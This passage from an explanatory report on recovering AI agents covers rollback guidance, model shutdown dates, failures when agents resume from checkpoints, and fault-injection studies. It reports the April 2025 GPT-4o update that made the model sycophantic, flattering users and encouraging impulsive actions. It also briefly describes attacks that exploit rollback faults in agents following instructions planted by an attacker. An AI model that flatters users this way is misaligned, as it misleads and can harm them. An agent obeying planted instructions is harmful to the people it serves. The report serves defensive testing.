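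The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends that teams tag the last configuration they know to be good as the baseline and roll back to that. The version immediately before the current one is a poor target because the team may have released it an hour earlier and never seen whether it was stable. The guidance also recommends that teams automate the rollback, so that it takes less than five minutes and starts when a person approves it or a quality measure crosses a threshold, and that they rehearse it every quarter.

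AWS is a vendor, and most of the steps it recommends use its own products. It gives no data on how many teams meet the five-minute target, but the target is still sensible for changing settings. In the shop's incident, the agent issued 400 refunds in two hours. At that average rate, it would issue about 17 more during a five-minute rollback, and probably others while staff decided to roll back.

The shop could follow AWS's guidance and still leave the set incomplete. AWS keeps prompts in one service and permissions and decision limits in another store, so a baseline has to record which versions belong together. AWS's list of what to version does not mention schedules, so the shop would have to add them.

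To test the rollback, the team can change all four parts in a copy of the system, run and time the procedure, and compare every setting with the baseline. It should then ask the agent to do something the baseline forbids, such as refunding an order. The payment tool itself should reject the refund. If the agent only declines in its reply, its permission to issue refunds may still be in place.

The platform that holds the configuration may also be shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists Agent Builder, one of its tools for making agents, for shutdown on 30 November 2026. A team whose only copy of a workflow is in such a tool will have nothing to restore after the shutdown, so the drill should start from an export stored elsewhere.

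### Rolling back a model: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of returning to an older model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. VentureBeat (2025) attributed the rollback to widespread reports of this behaviour, including support for users' delusions and destructive ideas.

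OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing had not stopped the release. The automated evaluations looked good, and the few users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback, and a drill of the rollback alone would have covered only the last day.

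Restoring the older model could not undo the replies users had already received from the newer one. OpenAI wrote that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and some users may have acted on such replies. The company also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Its account does not mention correcting memories saved while the update was live.

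### When the older model is gone or no longer fits

OpenAI could roll back because it still had the earlier version and the machines to run it. A company that rents a model depends on the provider for both and has little control over whether the model stays available. For example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It brought the model back within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026 but left it available through its API for the time being (OpenAI, 2026).

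Models in OpenAI's API stop accepting requests at what the company calls "shutdown". The forum post *Deprecation notice* reproduces an email that gave customers three to six months' warning of a round of shutdowns in 2026. One of the models, computer-use-preview-2025-03-11, was due to shut down on 23 July, 16 months after the date in its name. OpenAI will also disable variants that customers trained themselves when it deprecates the models they are based on.

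Model retirement notices can be hard to interpret. In the Microsoft forum post *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, Patel (2026) asked whether a retirement date also applied to the copy Microsoft hosts, fearing that a live system would go down.

Model names also cause confusion, because a provider may offer both a dated version, which stays the same, and an undated name that it can later point to a newer model. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the name gpt-5-mini would still work after the dated version shut down, and which model it would then refer to. If a configuration records only the undated name, the team can't tell from it which model they tested.

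A model drill should start by sending a request to the exact model version in the baseline. The team should also record that model's shutdown date beside the baseline, because it can't restore the baseline from that day on. Before then, the team needs to test a replacement and approve a new baseline. A company that runs a model on its own machines isn't bound by a provider's shutdown dates, but it has to back up the model files and the software that runs them, and restore both in the drill.

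After a rollback, an older model may still respond but not work with everything that has changed around it. Upgrading can cause the same problem. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, which offers business customers older models for a limited period while they adapt their workflows. Once those workflows depend on a newer model, rolling back can break them.

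| What has changed since the baseline | What can go wrong with the older model | What the drill checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | It ignores or misreads instructions that engineers wrote for the newer model, or the prompt is too long for it | Results on a fixed set of past tasks, against those recorded when the team approved the baseline |
| Tools | It calls a tool by an old name, or leaves out information that the tool now requires | One call to every tool in test mode, including calls that should fail |
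| Stored memory | It acts on false notes that the newer model saved, or cannot find the notes it needs | Tasks that depend on memory, run with a copy of the current notes |

Restoring Monday's prompt along with Monday's model removes the mismatch in the first row. Tools are harder to roll back when other programs also use them. If the payment company has changed its interface since Monday, the shop cannot restore the old interface and has to adapt the baseline.

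When restoring an agent's memory, the team has to decide which notes to keep as well as test the restore. If the shop deletes every note written since the model changed, it removes the false claim that 3,000 orders were late, but also loses a customer's new address. Keeping every note preserves both. The drill should plant one false note and one useful one, and check whether the team's procedure distinguishes them. Many memory stores search their notes using numerical representations from a separate model. If that model has changed too, the team may have to rebuild the search index before the agent can find anything.

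A language model can word the same answer differently on each run, so the fixed set of tasks will not always produce identical text. A better check for the shop's agent is to compare which tools it called, for which orders and for how much money. Each task should start as a fresh conversation, because work left half finished at the rollback raises separate problems.

### Why a test restore can pass when a production restore fails

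Drills in a test environment usually restore the backup into an empty database, so the team never practises merging it with live data. When a shop restores its live database, the database is already full and customers keep adding to it, so the shop has to stop taking orders, overwrite some of them or merge the backup with the newer data. Google notes that recovering from damage that went unnoticed for a long time often requires such a merge, which makes the restore much more complicated.

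Isolation also removes connections that might fail. A simulated payment service accepts the restored system, but the real one may reject it because its key has expired or its address is unfamiliar. Engineers often have full control of the test machines, but a production setting may stop them from overwriting the database until a manager approves, which could delay a recovery at night.

A drill on an idle system can also miss problems that appear under load. The copy may reach 200 MB/s on idle test storage but run more slowly when it shares the disks with customers' requests. An older model that handles 50 test conversations may hit the provider's usage limits once every customer returns. AWS's five-minute target for an agent's settings may be realistic, but OpenAI needed a day to move ChatGPT back to an earlier model.

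NIST recommends testing in conditions as close to normal operation as possible, using the organisation's everyday components where feasible. Few companies will overwrite their live database for practice, but the shop could keep a fictitious customer in its production system, with orders, a few small payments and notes in the agent's memory. Staff could deliberately damage those records and restore them while real customers carry on shopping.

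That drill would test the live credentials, the connections and the merge, but it would use too little data to check the 5 h 27 min. The shop still needs a full-size restore in isolation for that. In a real recovery, the shop can combine the two approaches, as the Google Music team did when it tried the last steps on a small sample of recovered tracks before returning the rest to users.

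## What goes wrong when an agent resumes from a checkpoint

Most restore drills end once the restored system passes its checks. But an agent that rolls back halfway through a job must then continue the job, with some steps done, some approvals used and some messages already sent. Wu and colleagues found that even when recovery software restores a checkpoint perfectly, the agent can still take the wrong next step, because that step depends on something outside the checkpoint.

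### When the software saves and how it resumes

The three recovery boundaries are the framework (LangGraph), files (Cline) and the whole machine (E2B). These tools also differ in when they save and how they resume.

LangGraph treats a job as a graph of steps, runs the steps in rounds, and saves its state after each round. When someone resumes from a saved round, LangGraph keeps everything up to that round and runs the later steps again, including their calls to the language model and to tools.

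Cline, a coding agent that works inside a programmer's editor, saves a copy of the workspace after each file change or terminal command. It links each copy to a position in the task history.

E2B provides sandboxes, which are isolated cloud machines where agents run programs. Developers decide when to take a snapshot of a sandbox. E2B briefly pauses the sandbox while it saves the snapshot, and can later start a new sandbox from it.

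With any of the three, a rollback leaves restored components working alongside others that may have kept running or restarted from scratch, in an outside world that has changed since the checkpoint. An uninterrupted run might never have produced this combination.

Resuming from a checkpoint is safe only if the resulting history could have happened without the rollback. The agent can end up in a state that could not occur without a rollback, such as having a passing test result alongside a version of the file that nobody tested. It can also end up in an ordinary state but take a next step that should be impossible. For example, the restored state may show that an invoice is approved but unpaid when the payment has already gone out, so the agent uses the same approval to pay it again.

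### Five failures

Wu and colleagues identify five ways in which this happens. The examples here adapt theirs to the online shop.

Missing state means the checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. Suppose the agent checks a new price list and LangGraph saves the note "price list checked", but the list is in a temporary folder that LangGraph does not save. The machine crashes and comes back with last month's list in the folder. The agent reads its note, assumes the list has been checked, and publishes last month's prices. The unsaved files can also be newer than the checkpoint. If the folder survives the crash but the agent returns to an earlier step, the agent may find files that it has no record of writing.

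State is inconsistent when the recovery software restores all the parts, but from different moments. The agent corrects the refund rules, tests them and notes that the test passed. An engineer then uses Cline to restore the files from before the correction while keeping the task history. The agent now has the faulty file and a record that the corrected version passed. Formally, a checkpoint is consistent if it includes every earlier event that the events in it depended on. The restored state is inconsistent because it includes the test but not the correction that was tested.

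A sound checkpoint can become out of date if the outside world changes after the agent saves it. Suppose an agent saves a list of managers who should receive the weekly sales report, and one of them then leaves the company. After a rollback, the agent sends the report to the old list. Wu and colleagues write Γ(*s*, *W*) = 1 when the assumptions in saved state *s* hold in world *W*. Here, Γ is 1 when the agent saves the list and 0 when it resumes.

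Divergent replay occurs because a language model, or any tool that involves chance, may produce a different output the second time it runs. Suppose the shop's agent tests a new checkout page with a random selection of tests, which has a 90% chance of catching a certain fault. The first run catches the fault, but the agent crashes before saving the result. The replay then has a 10% chance of missing the fault and letting the page go live. The risk grows with repeated rollbacks. Over three tries, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

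A forgotten effect is an action the agent took after the checkpoint, so rolling back erases its only record of the action. For example, an agent might order 50 boxes of packaging, roll back, and order 50 more. Even if it does not repeat the order, it cannot cancel the first one because it no longer has the order number.

An attacker can exploit these failures without altering a checkpoint or breaking the recovery software. In demonstrations by Wu and colleagues, a Hermes agent released code containing malware because the cleaned version had passed a check. A Cline agent set up mail forwarding on a real mailbox instead of a test one, and a LangGraph agent paid an invoice twice under one approval.

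### How often the failures occur

Wu and colleagues measured the five failures using 347 task traces from two public benchmarks. Of these, 241 came from Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work such as configuring systems, and 106 from AgentBench, where agents run shell commands, query databases or do chores in a simulated house. The team ran them on five frameworks, always with the model DeepSeek-v4, for a total of 1,735 runs. After each run finished, they restored one random checkpoint and reran the later steps, repeating this three times when looking for divergent replay.

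Software agents did most of the analysis. They recorded each run, worked out which events depended on which, marked places where a failure could occur, and then restored the checkpoint to see whether the failure happened. The table gives the number of runs with each failure, out of 347 per framework. One run can count in several rows.

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | Share of all runs |
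|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent state | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 11.4% |
| Divergent replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 67.7% |
| Forgotten effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2.3% |

Saving more does not always make resuming safer. LangGraph and CrewAI had no inconsistent states because they save only their own records, all at one moment. Hermes and Cline also handle files, which introduces the problem of keeping the files consistent with the conversation. E2B avoids both missing and inconsistent state by saving files and memory together. A team that runs its agent framework outside the sandbox would lose that advantage because the snapshot would not include the framework's records.

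Forgotten effects were rare mainly because few benchmark tasks have lasting effects on outside services. Most work on local files, databases or simulated rooms. The 2.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to an agent that issues refunds all day. The team's manual check found that the analysis missed about one forgotten effect in ten, but correcting for that would add only about four cases.

### How to read the two-thirds figures

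The figures for missing state and divergent replay depend on a broad definition. Wu and colleagues count state as "security-relevant" if changing it can make the task fail or alter its outcome. This can include an agent that takes a different route after a rollback and writes a broken script, as well as one that pays twice. The 67% figures are better read as the share of runs in which a rollback could spoil the work. Some of these failures are real security problems. The team built attacks from a sample of 30 and all 30 succeeded, though the attacks assumed that the agent was following instructions planted by an attacker.

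A smaller worry is that the same model ran the tasks and reconstructed what had happened, so it could have misread its own logs. The researchers inspected every case by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported failures were real and that the analyst agents had missed 0.1% of actual failures. This check can catch misread logs, but it doesn't narrow the definition.

How the team set up each framework matters more. For LangGraph and CrewAI, the team used one general workflow for every task, whereas a developer who knew the task might save the important files as part of the workflow's state. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the team took a snapshot after every tool call. The paper describes CrewAI as saving checkpoints after each completed task in one place and at the start of a task in another, so CrewAI's result of zero for a changed outside world is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues warn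 against ranking the frameworks by these results.

The choice of checkpoint also affects the counts. After a crash, an agent normally resumes from its latest checkpoint, and little has changed since then. In this study, each task finished before the agent was rolled back to a random earlier checkpoint, so files and other parts the checkpoint didn't cover had more time to change. This imitates a person undoing an agent's work reasonably well, but it probably overstates missing state after a crash. On the other hand, testing only one checkpoint per run must have missed runs in which a different checkpoint would have failed.

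Some of the causes are easy to fix. Across the runs, the team found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on when the agent read them, including "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). If the shop's agent writes "orders as of 14:00 on Tuesday" instead of "current orders", the note still means the same thing after a rollback. Replays also diverged more when the saved state did not specify the next step, what counted as success or what software was available. Including this information in the checkpoint leaves the model fewer ways to diverge.

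### Why the order of acting and recording cannot solve the problem

An obvious repair for forgotten effects is to change when the agent writes its record. Wu and colleagues tested this on 96 workflows: 30 payments, 31 messages and 35 cases of creating or changing a resource. They built two versions of each workflow, one that acted before saving a record and one that saved the record first. They caused a failure between the two steps and let the framework resume from its latest checkpoint.

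Performing an action before recording it caused errors in 90 workflows, typically because the agent repeated the action after resuming. Recording the action first caused errors in 93, typically because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. The team placed every failure at the worst possible point, so these counts don't show how likely a crash is to cause trouble. If a refund job takes a minute and the gap between the action and its record lasts half a second, a crash at a random moment in the job has a 1 in 120 chance of falling in the gap. A slow payment service makes the gap longer, though, and an attacker may be able to choose when the crash happens.

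Ordering fails for a reason that no better framework can remove. Suppose the agent stops while issuing a refund:

| Order of steps | When the agent stops | Its record after restarting | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, then record | Before acting | Not done | No refund |
| Act, then record | Between the steps | Not done | Refund issued |
| Record, then act | Between the steps | Done | No refund |
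| Record, then act | After acting | Done | Refund issued |

If the shop acts before the agent records the refund, a record of "not done" can mean either that no refund was issued or that the refund went through. The agent should issue the refund in the first case and do nothing in the second, but it can't tell them apart from its record. If the agent records the refund first, "done" is ambiguous in the same way. A rule based only on the agent's record must get one of the cases wrong.

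The agent needs either outside information or an action it can safely repeat. Wu and colleagues suggest transactions, idempotent requests or lasting records of effects. The shop's software could save an ID for each refund before sending it with the request. After a restart it would send the same ID, and a payment company that recognises the ID would return the first result instead of paying again. If the company offers no such protection, the shop can reconcile by asking whether the refund exists.

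Many email systems offer neither, so the shop has to decide for each kind of message whether to risk sending it twice or not at all. Repeating a delivery notice is fine because a second copy only mildly annoys the customer. A discount code for one customer should go out at most once, even if a crash sometimes prevents it from being sent.

### When the model writes a different request

Request IDs prevent duplicates only if the second request carries the same ID as the first. A conventional program can resend the same request, but a language model writes it again from scratch. *ACRFence* (March 2026) describes how the new request gets a new ID, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Setting the model's randomness to zero does not reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output.

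The experiment used the coding agent Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated IDs. The checkpoint came just before the payment. All 10 runs with a restore produced a second payment, and none of the 10 runs without one did, which rules out the possibility that this model simply tends to pay twice. The experiment shows that the protection can fail completely, but it does not establish a general failure rate because it covered only one model and one simulated bank. For the shop, the result means that ordinary software should create the ID and keep it where a rollback cannot erase it, and the model should not be able to change it.

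A rollback can restore used permissions in the same way. If a manager approves one deletion and the agent carries it out, a rollback to the moment after the approval gives the agent that permission again. In *ACRFence*, an approval service that checked only whether the permission was genuine accepted it a second time in both tries. A service that kept its own list of used permissions rejected every reuse. Two tries is a very small sample, but chance plays little part here because a service without a list can't detect reuse. A user of HashiCorp Vault, a product that stores passwords and keys, reported a similar fault in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot.

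*ACRFence* proposes a layer between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the log. If a request has the same purpose as a logged action, the layer returns the old answer without acting again. If the amount or recipient differs, the layer blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch. If the request needs a permission that has already been used up, the layer warns the agent. The paper does not build the layer, so nobody has shown how well it works, and the comparing model could make mistakes or be tricked.

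The paper also looked for user reports of repeated or stale tool effects in 12 frameworks and found some for each. Users reported resent emails in CrewAI and extra card charges after retries in n8n, a workflow automation tool. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

### What a framework promises when it resumes

Developers could guard against some of this if they knew what their framework does on resuming, but the documented behavior differs between frameworks. According to the documentation, CrewAI's checkpoint feature skips completed work, and LangGraph keeps the results of completed steps. LlamaIndex Workflows is documented as running some completed work again, so developers need to make that work safe to repeat. A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another gets no warning that this behavior is different.

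Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, proposes a common contract with six properties:

- The agent continues from the state that it last recorded.
- An action that took effect before the interruption does not take effect again.
- If someone goes back to a decision and answers it differently, the new branch follows the new answer.
- The framework refuses to save invalid data.
- One approval counts once.
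- Two recoveries from identical records make the same choice about which steps to repeat.

The contract also requires that the job can eventually finish. Otherwise, a framework could avoid repeating payments by never resuming anything. Callers must also be able to mark a request as a new branch, which Khan proves is necessary. If the answer "yes" arrives twice for the same question, the second may be an accidental copy, which the framework should ignore, or a deliberate request for a second branch, which it should act on. If the copy and the deliberate request are identical, no program can handle both cases correctly.

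This proof also limits the remedy in *ACRFence*. Comparing requests can show that a recipient has changed, but it can't show whether a customer wants to send the same friend the same amount again, so the caller has to supply that information.

Khan tested five frameworks against the contract, replacing the language model with small fixed programs so that the model could not be the cause of a repeated action. A separate ledger counted the actions. Each framework behaved differently from the others.

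LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated completed steps after a crash, even when it had already saved their results, but not after a pause for approval. Khan killed one small workflow after each of its five saves. The agent resumed every time, but it repeated completed work in all four cases where the crash came before the end of the job.

LangGraph also failed when the tester returned to an approval and changed the answer. It saved the new answer but acted on the old one. The same thing happened in all 80 runs with two live Claude models. A manager at the shop who rolled back to a refund decision to refuse it could trigger the refund a second time.

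CrewAI's failure was harder to see. The first step of a test job added 1 to a counter and the second added 10, so the correct total was 11. After a crash and a restore from a checkpoint, the counter was at 11, but according to the ledger, the first step had run twice. CrewAI had rebuilt its state from the initial values, which hid the repetition. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the agent's state looked correct. Khan tested CrewAI's event-driven flows, not its teams of agents.

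Pydantic-graph, another workflow library, could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step, so it repeated nothing. LlamaIndex Workflows repeated steps in the cases described in its documentation. AutoGen AgentChat, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents, passed the few tests that applied to it. In all three frameworks that can wait for an approval across a crash, the approval request survived the crash and one answer led to only one action.

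LangGraph ignored a second copy of an approval that arrived after the job had finished. But when two processes delivered the approval at the same moment, the action ran twice in each of 10 tries, and with 16 processes it ran 16 times in each of 10 tries. LangGraph marks the approval as used only after the approved step ends, so a slower step leaves more time for a second approval to run the action again. This may happen if two managers click "approve" within a few seconds of each other.

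DBOS, an engine that records the result of each step in a database, passed every test that Khan ran on it, but took 2.9 to 5 times as long to respond to an approval. Khan also offers an add-on for LangGraph that accepts only one of several simultaneous answers. The add-on is off by default because it can treat viewing a waiting job as answering it.

Khan is an independent researcher working alone, and outsiders could not freely rerun the tests because the code was still private when the paper appeared. Khan claims only that these faults exist in particular versions and does not estimate how often they occur in use. Knowing that they exist is still useful for planning a test, because most of them appeared on every try.

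### What a test of agent rollback should check

Teams cannot look up how well agents recover. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on agents' memory and state and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the state had gone bad, or what resources it took, although the survey mentions two recent proposals for measuring recovery. The count of 27 is rough, because two people who separately classified a sample agreed on 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. The count also combines undoing a change to the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished job and reversing an effect on the outside world. The survey covered work up to June 2026, so it missed the August studies by Khan and by Wu and colleagues, but those measure faults in particular set-ups and do not give a recovery rate either.

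A team therefore has to test its own agent. It should begin by listing everything that the agent's next step relies on, including files, notes, running programs, approvals and outside records, and marking which of these the checkpoint restores. The shop could then run these tests with a fictitious customer:

| What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Changes a file after the agent has checked it, then rolls back the agent's record but not the file | The agent checks the file again before using it |
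| Restores the files and the conversation to different moments, if the product allows it | The agent does not rely on a test result from another version |
| Cancels the customer's order after the checkpoint, then rolls back | The agent looks up the order again and sends nothing |
| Rolls back and replays the same job several times | Every replay stays within the original approval, and a failed check stays failed |
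| Stops the agent after the payment company accepts a refund but before the agent records it | The payment company's records show one refund |
| Goes back to an approval and answers "no" instead of "yes" | No new refund goes out |
| Sends a used approval again, first on its own and then from two processes at once | The approval leads to one refund |

The tester should count refunds in the payment company's records and emails in the customer's inbox rather than rely on the agent's own state, because CrewAI's state gave a correct-looking total of 11. The tester also has to confirm that the job finishes, because otherwise an agent that freezes after every rollback will pass most of the checks in the table.

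The sudden death of the whole process disrupts an agent more than an error inside a program that keeps running. In one of Khan's LangGraph tests with two parallel steps, a completed step kept its result after an error but ran again after the process died. The team should therefore test by killing the process, and should do so before the action, between the action and its record, after the record, and while the agent waits for an approval. It should test resuming from both the latest checkpoint and an older one, because an agent normally resumes from the latest after a crash, but a person undoing a mistake may choose an older one.

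The test should include both scripted steps and the real model. A script repeats the same request every time, which makes faults in the framework easy to find. But it would not reproduce the double payments in *ACRFence*, which happened because the model made up a new ID.

Finally, a result holds only for the versions that the team tested. In one of Khan's early runs, CrewAI appeared to write no checkpoint files under its documented settings. When Khan specified the exact version of every software component, CrewAI did write the files under the same settings, and Khan withdrew the finding. Users had also reported two faults in how LangGraph 1.1 resumed, and both were gone in version 1.2.9. An upgrade can also bring a fault back, so the shop should record every version with the result and repeat the tests before each upgrade goes live.

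## Fault injection and chaos experiments

Killing an agent after it issues a refund but before it records the refund is a simple case of fault injection. In a chaos engineering experiment, engineers predict what a failure will do, cause it, often on a live system, and compare the result with their prediction.

### How Netflix runs an experiment

Netflix has long used a program called Chaos Monkey, which randomly shuts down virtual machines that serve its customers. It runs only during working hours, when engineers can respond quickly if a service fails. Netflix later added larger exercises such as Chaos Kong, which simulates the outage of an entire Amazon cloud region once a month and sends customers' requests to other regions.

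Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, set out the method behind these exercises. Their example is the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, videos should simply start from the beginning. An experiment to check this has six steps:

1. Choose a measurable output that shows normal behaviour. Netflix counts how many customers start a video each second, because this number follows a predictable daily pattern and falls when people can't watch.
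2. Predict that the output will stay normal despite the fault.
3. Limit who is affected. Netflix picks a small percentage of users and splits them into two groups.
4. Inject a realistic fault for one group. Here, all of that group's requests to the bookmark service fail.
5. Stop early if there are signs of trouble. Slow responses can be a reason to stop even while customers are still starting videos as usual.
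6. Compare the two groups.

A difference between the groups exposes a weakness, and engineers gain confidence if there is none. That confidence fades because Netflix changes its code and settings hundreds of times a day, so Basiri and colleagues want experiments to run automatically and repeatedly. For agents, AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends that teams inject faults at least monthly and write down in advance which fallback should start, how much degradation they will accept, and how long recovery may take.

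The online shop can use the same steps, but it needs to watch a different output. Netflix's measure shows whether people can use the service. The shop's equivalent, completed orders per hour, would look normal even if the agent refunded every customer twice. A better measure is the number of refunds the payment company records for each approved refund, which should always be one.

If the shop has too few refunds to split customers into groups, it can compare a control phase with an experimental phase, as *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) does. This comparison is weaker than one between groups because something else may change between the phases.

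### Choosing faults from what a correct result depends on

Random faults can miss rare combinations that cause harm. Suppose the shop's system has 20 parts that can fail, and it gets refund data either from the payment company's direct reply or from a nightly job that downloads a list of refunds. Lasting harm occurs only if both routes fail, and a random pair of parts has a 1 in 190 chance of being that pair. Lineage-driven fault injection, which Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein described in 2015, works backwards from a correct result. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) explains that the tool traces what a successful result depended on, writes the dependencies as a logical formula, and solves it for sets of failures that could have prevented the result. For the shop, the formula is "direct reply or nightly job", so the tool would fail both.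 If the result still came out right, there must be another route, which the tool could trace in the next round. With an agent, a team should trace several successful runs, because a language model may use different tools each time.

### A controlled study of interrupted actions

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) used fault injection to test what happens when a crash or a lost reply interrupts an agent's action. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its single author built both the agent software and the system the agent acted on.

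Xu wrote 24 test cases, collected two responses per case from each of two language models, and replayed the same 96 responses in every version of the software. No model ran during the tests, so any difference between versions came from the software. The agent could add an alert, create or update a ticket, or change a case's state. The target system kept its own record of every change, so Xu could compare what had happened with what the software had recorded.

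Xu injected ten classes of fault:

- The agent's permission is invalid or out of date.
- The software crashes after reserving an action.
- The software crashes just before the action takes effect.
- The action takes effect, but the reply is lost or late.
- The action takes effect, but the software crashes before completing its record.
- The software cannot save its evidence of the action.
- The final entry in its record fails.
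- Someone pauses or stops the agent.
- The same request arrives twice.
- Someone tampers with the evidence.

The full version of the software checks permission before acting and keeps an action ledger, a lasting record of what it is about to do and what it has finished. Each action has a fixed ID, which the target system uses to ensure that repeating a request has no further effect. After a crash, the software reconciles its ledger with the target's records. It also seals its evidence so that later changes can be detected.

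Xu compared this version with three simpler ones that had no ledger, no protection against repeats and no recovery path, and with three others that each lacked one safeguard or group of safeguards. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux, including 4,000 on each without any fault. The counts below were identical on both systems.

| Outcome | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken without valid permission | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 with no effective permission check |
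| Action took effect more than once | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
| Outcome unknown after a crash that followed an action | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |
| Action took effect, but the ledger had no final entry | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger |
| Successful recovery | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger |
| Tampering detected | 89 of 89 | 0 of 89 without sealed evidence |

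The version without the ledger still repeated no actions in 300 trials, and the version without reconciliation repeated none in 200. Preventing duplicates was therefore not enough to make the agent recover.

Xu could not confirm from the original trials that the lost and late replies had occurred as planned, and so ran a follow-up after seeing the first results. The simpler versions repeated an action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version in none. All the repeats involved alerts or tickets. Moving a case was safe even in the simpler versions because the target allowed the move only from the expected state, and the first request had already changed that state. The shop could use the same protection by making its payment tool refund an order only if the order's status is "paid".

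### What happens after one crash

The fifth fault on Xu's list could also occur with a refund instead of a ticket. The agent's software checks its permission, enters the refund in the ledger, marks it "in flight" and sends it with an ID. The payment company pays the customer, but the software crashes before it can mark the refund "complete". The shop's safeguards determine what it finds after a restart.

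| Safeguards | Payment company's records | Shop's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check only | Two refunds if the agent tries again | No ledger |
| Refund ID and reconciliation, without a ledger | One refund | No ledger |
| Refund ID and ledger, without reconciliation | One refund | In flight |
| Refund ID, ledger and reconciliation | One refund | Complete |

A test that counted only refunds would pass the last three rows. But without a ledger, the shop has paid a customer and has no record of its own. If it later had to reverse the agent's mistakes, this refund would be missing from its list. With a ledger but no reconciliation, staff can see that a refund was under way but not whether the money moved, so they can't safely close the order, pay the customer again or ask for the money back.

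During reconciliation, the software checks with the payment company whether the refund exists. If the company confirms that it does, the software marks the refund complete. If the company confirms that it doesn't, the software can send it. If the company can't tell, the refund stays open for a person to investigate.

Resending the same ID could also show whether an action went through if the company returns the first result, but Xu's version without reconciliation reported any unfinished action as ambiguous.

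These safeguards cut the software's throughput to roughly one-seventh. On Windows, the full version completed 3 actions per second, against about 21 for the simplest version. On Linux, it completed 42, against 319. Even 3 actions per second, or 10,800 an hour, is far more than the shop's refunds require, but the slowdown could matter for an agent that makes thousands of small changes. Checking permission alone caused no measurable slowdown and blocked every unauthorised action, so a team could add that safeguard first.

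Safeguards can also keep software from finishing an action. When Xu stopped the full version from saving its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it would not mark an action complete without proof. In 25 of the comparisons with the simplest version, both versions carried out the action exactly once, but only the simplest version finished. A shop may prefer an unfinished refund to an unproven one, but someone then has to work through the unresolved cases.

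The counts are less informative than their size suggests, because Xu reused a few cases many times. In the follow-up, the full version did better than the simplest in 8 of 12 cases and equally well in the other 4, which is much weaker evidence than 0 against 66 in 100 trials. The Windows and Linux tests used the same inputs, so they are not independent. Removing the ledger removed four functions at once, so the study cannot show which of them a recovery needs. Xu holds a patent on a related agent system and has not published the data or code. The distinction between preventing duplicates and recovering is better supported than the percentages, because it follows from how the software works.

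### How well agents cope with faults

Xu kept the model's responses fixed. Other researchers inject faults while a model is running, to see whether it can still finish its task.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) ran 1,280 episodes with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models. The 20 tasks covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Faults included timeouts, rate limits on tool calls, incomplete answers and changed data formats. Gupta also reworded the requests, which lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

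When Gupta injected faults, ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting, lost 7.5 percentage points, and Reflexion agents, which also review their own failures, lost 10. By Gupta's count, ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52.

Gupta concludes that rate limits are the most damaging fault, but the evidence is weak. Agents passed 93.75% of episodes with rate limits alone and 96.25% with a mixture of faults. Each figure comes from 80 episodes, so the difference is two passes (75 against 77).

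AgentChaos injects faults between the agent and the language model rather than between the agent and its tools. The project's web page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, lists 65 fault settings, which the team tried on five agent systems with four models. The settings include server errors, empty replies and replies cut to 30% of their length, and a fault can occur once, on every call or in bursts. The largest average drops in performance, close to 50 percentage points, were in MapCoder, which passes programming tasks along a chain of agents.

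The project's own figures don't support its claim that agent systems rank identically with all four models, and that design therefore matters and the model doesn't. On one set of programming tasks, EvoMAC lost the least of the four systems compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, but with GPT-5.2 it lost more than two of the other three did. Only MapCoder has the same rank, last, with every model.

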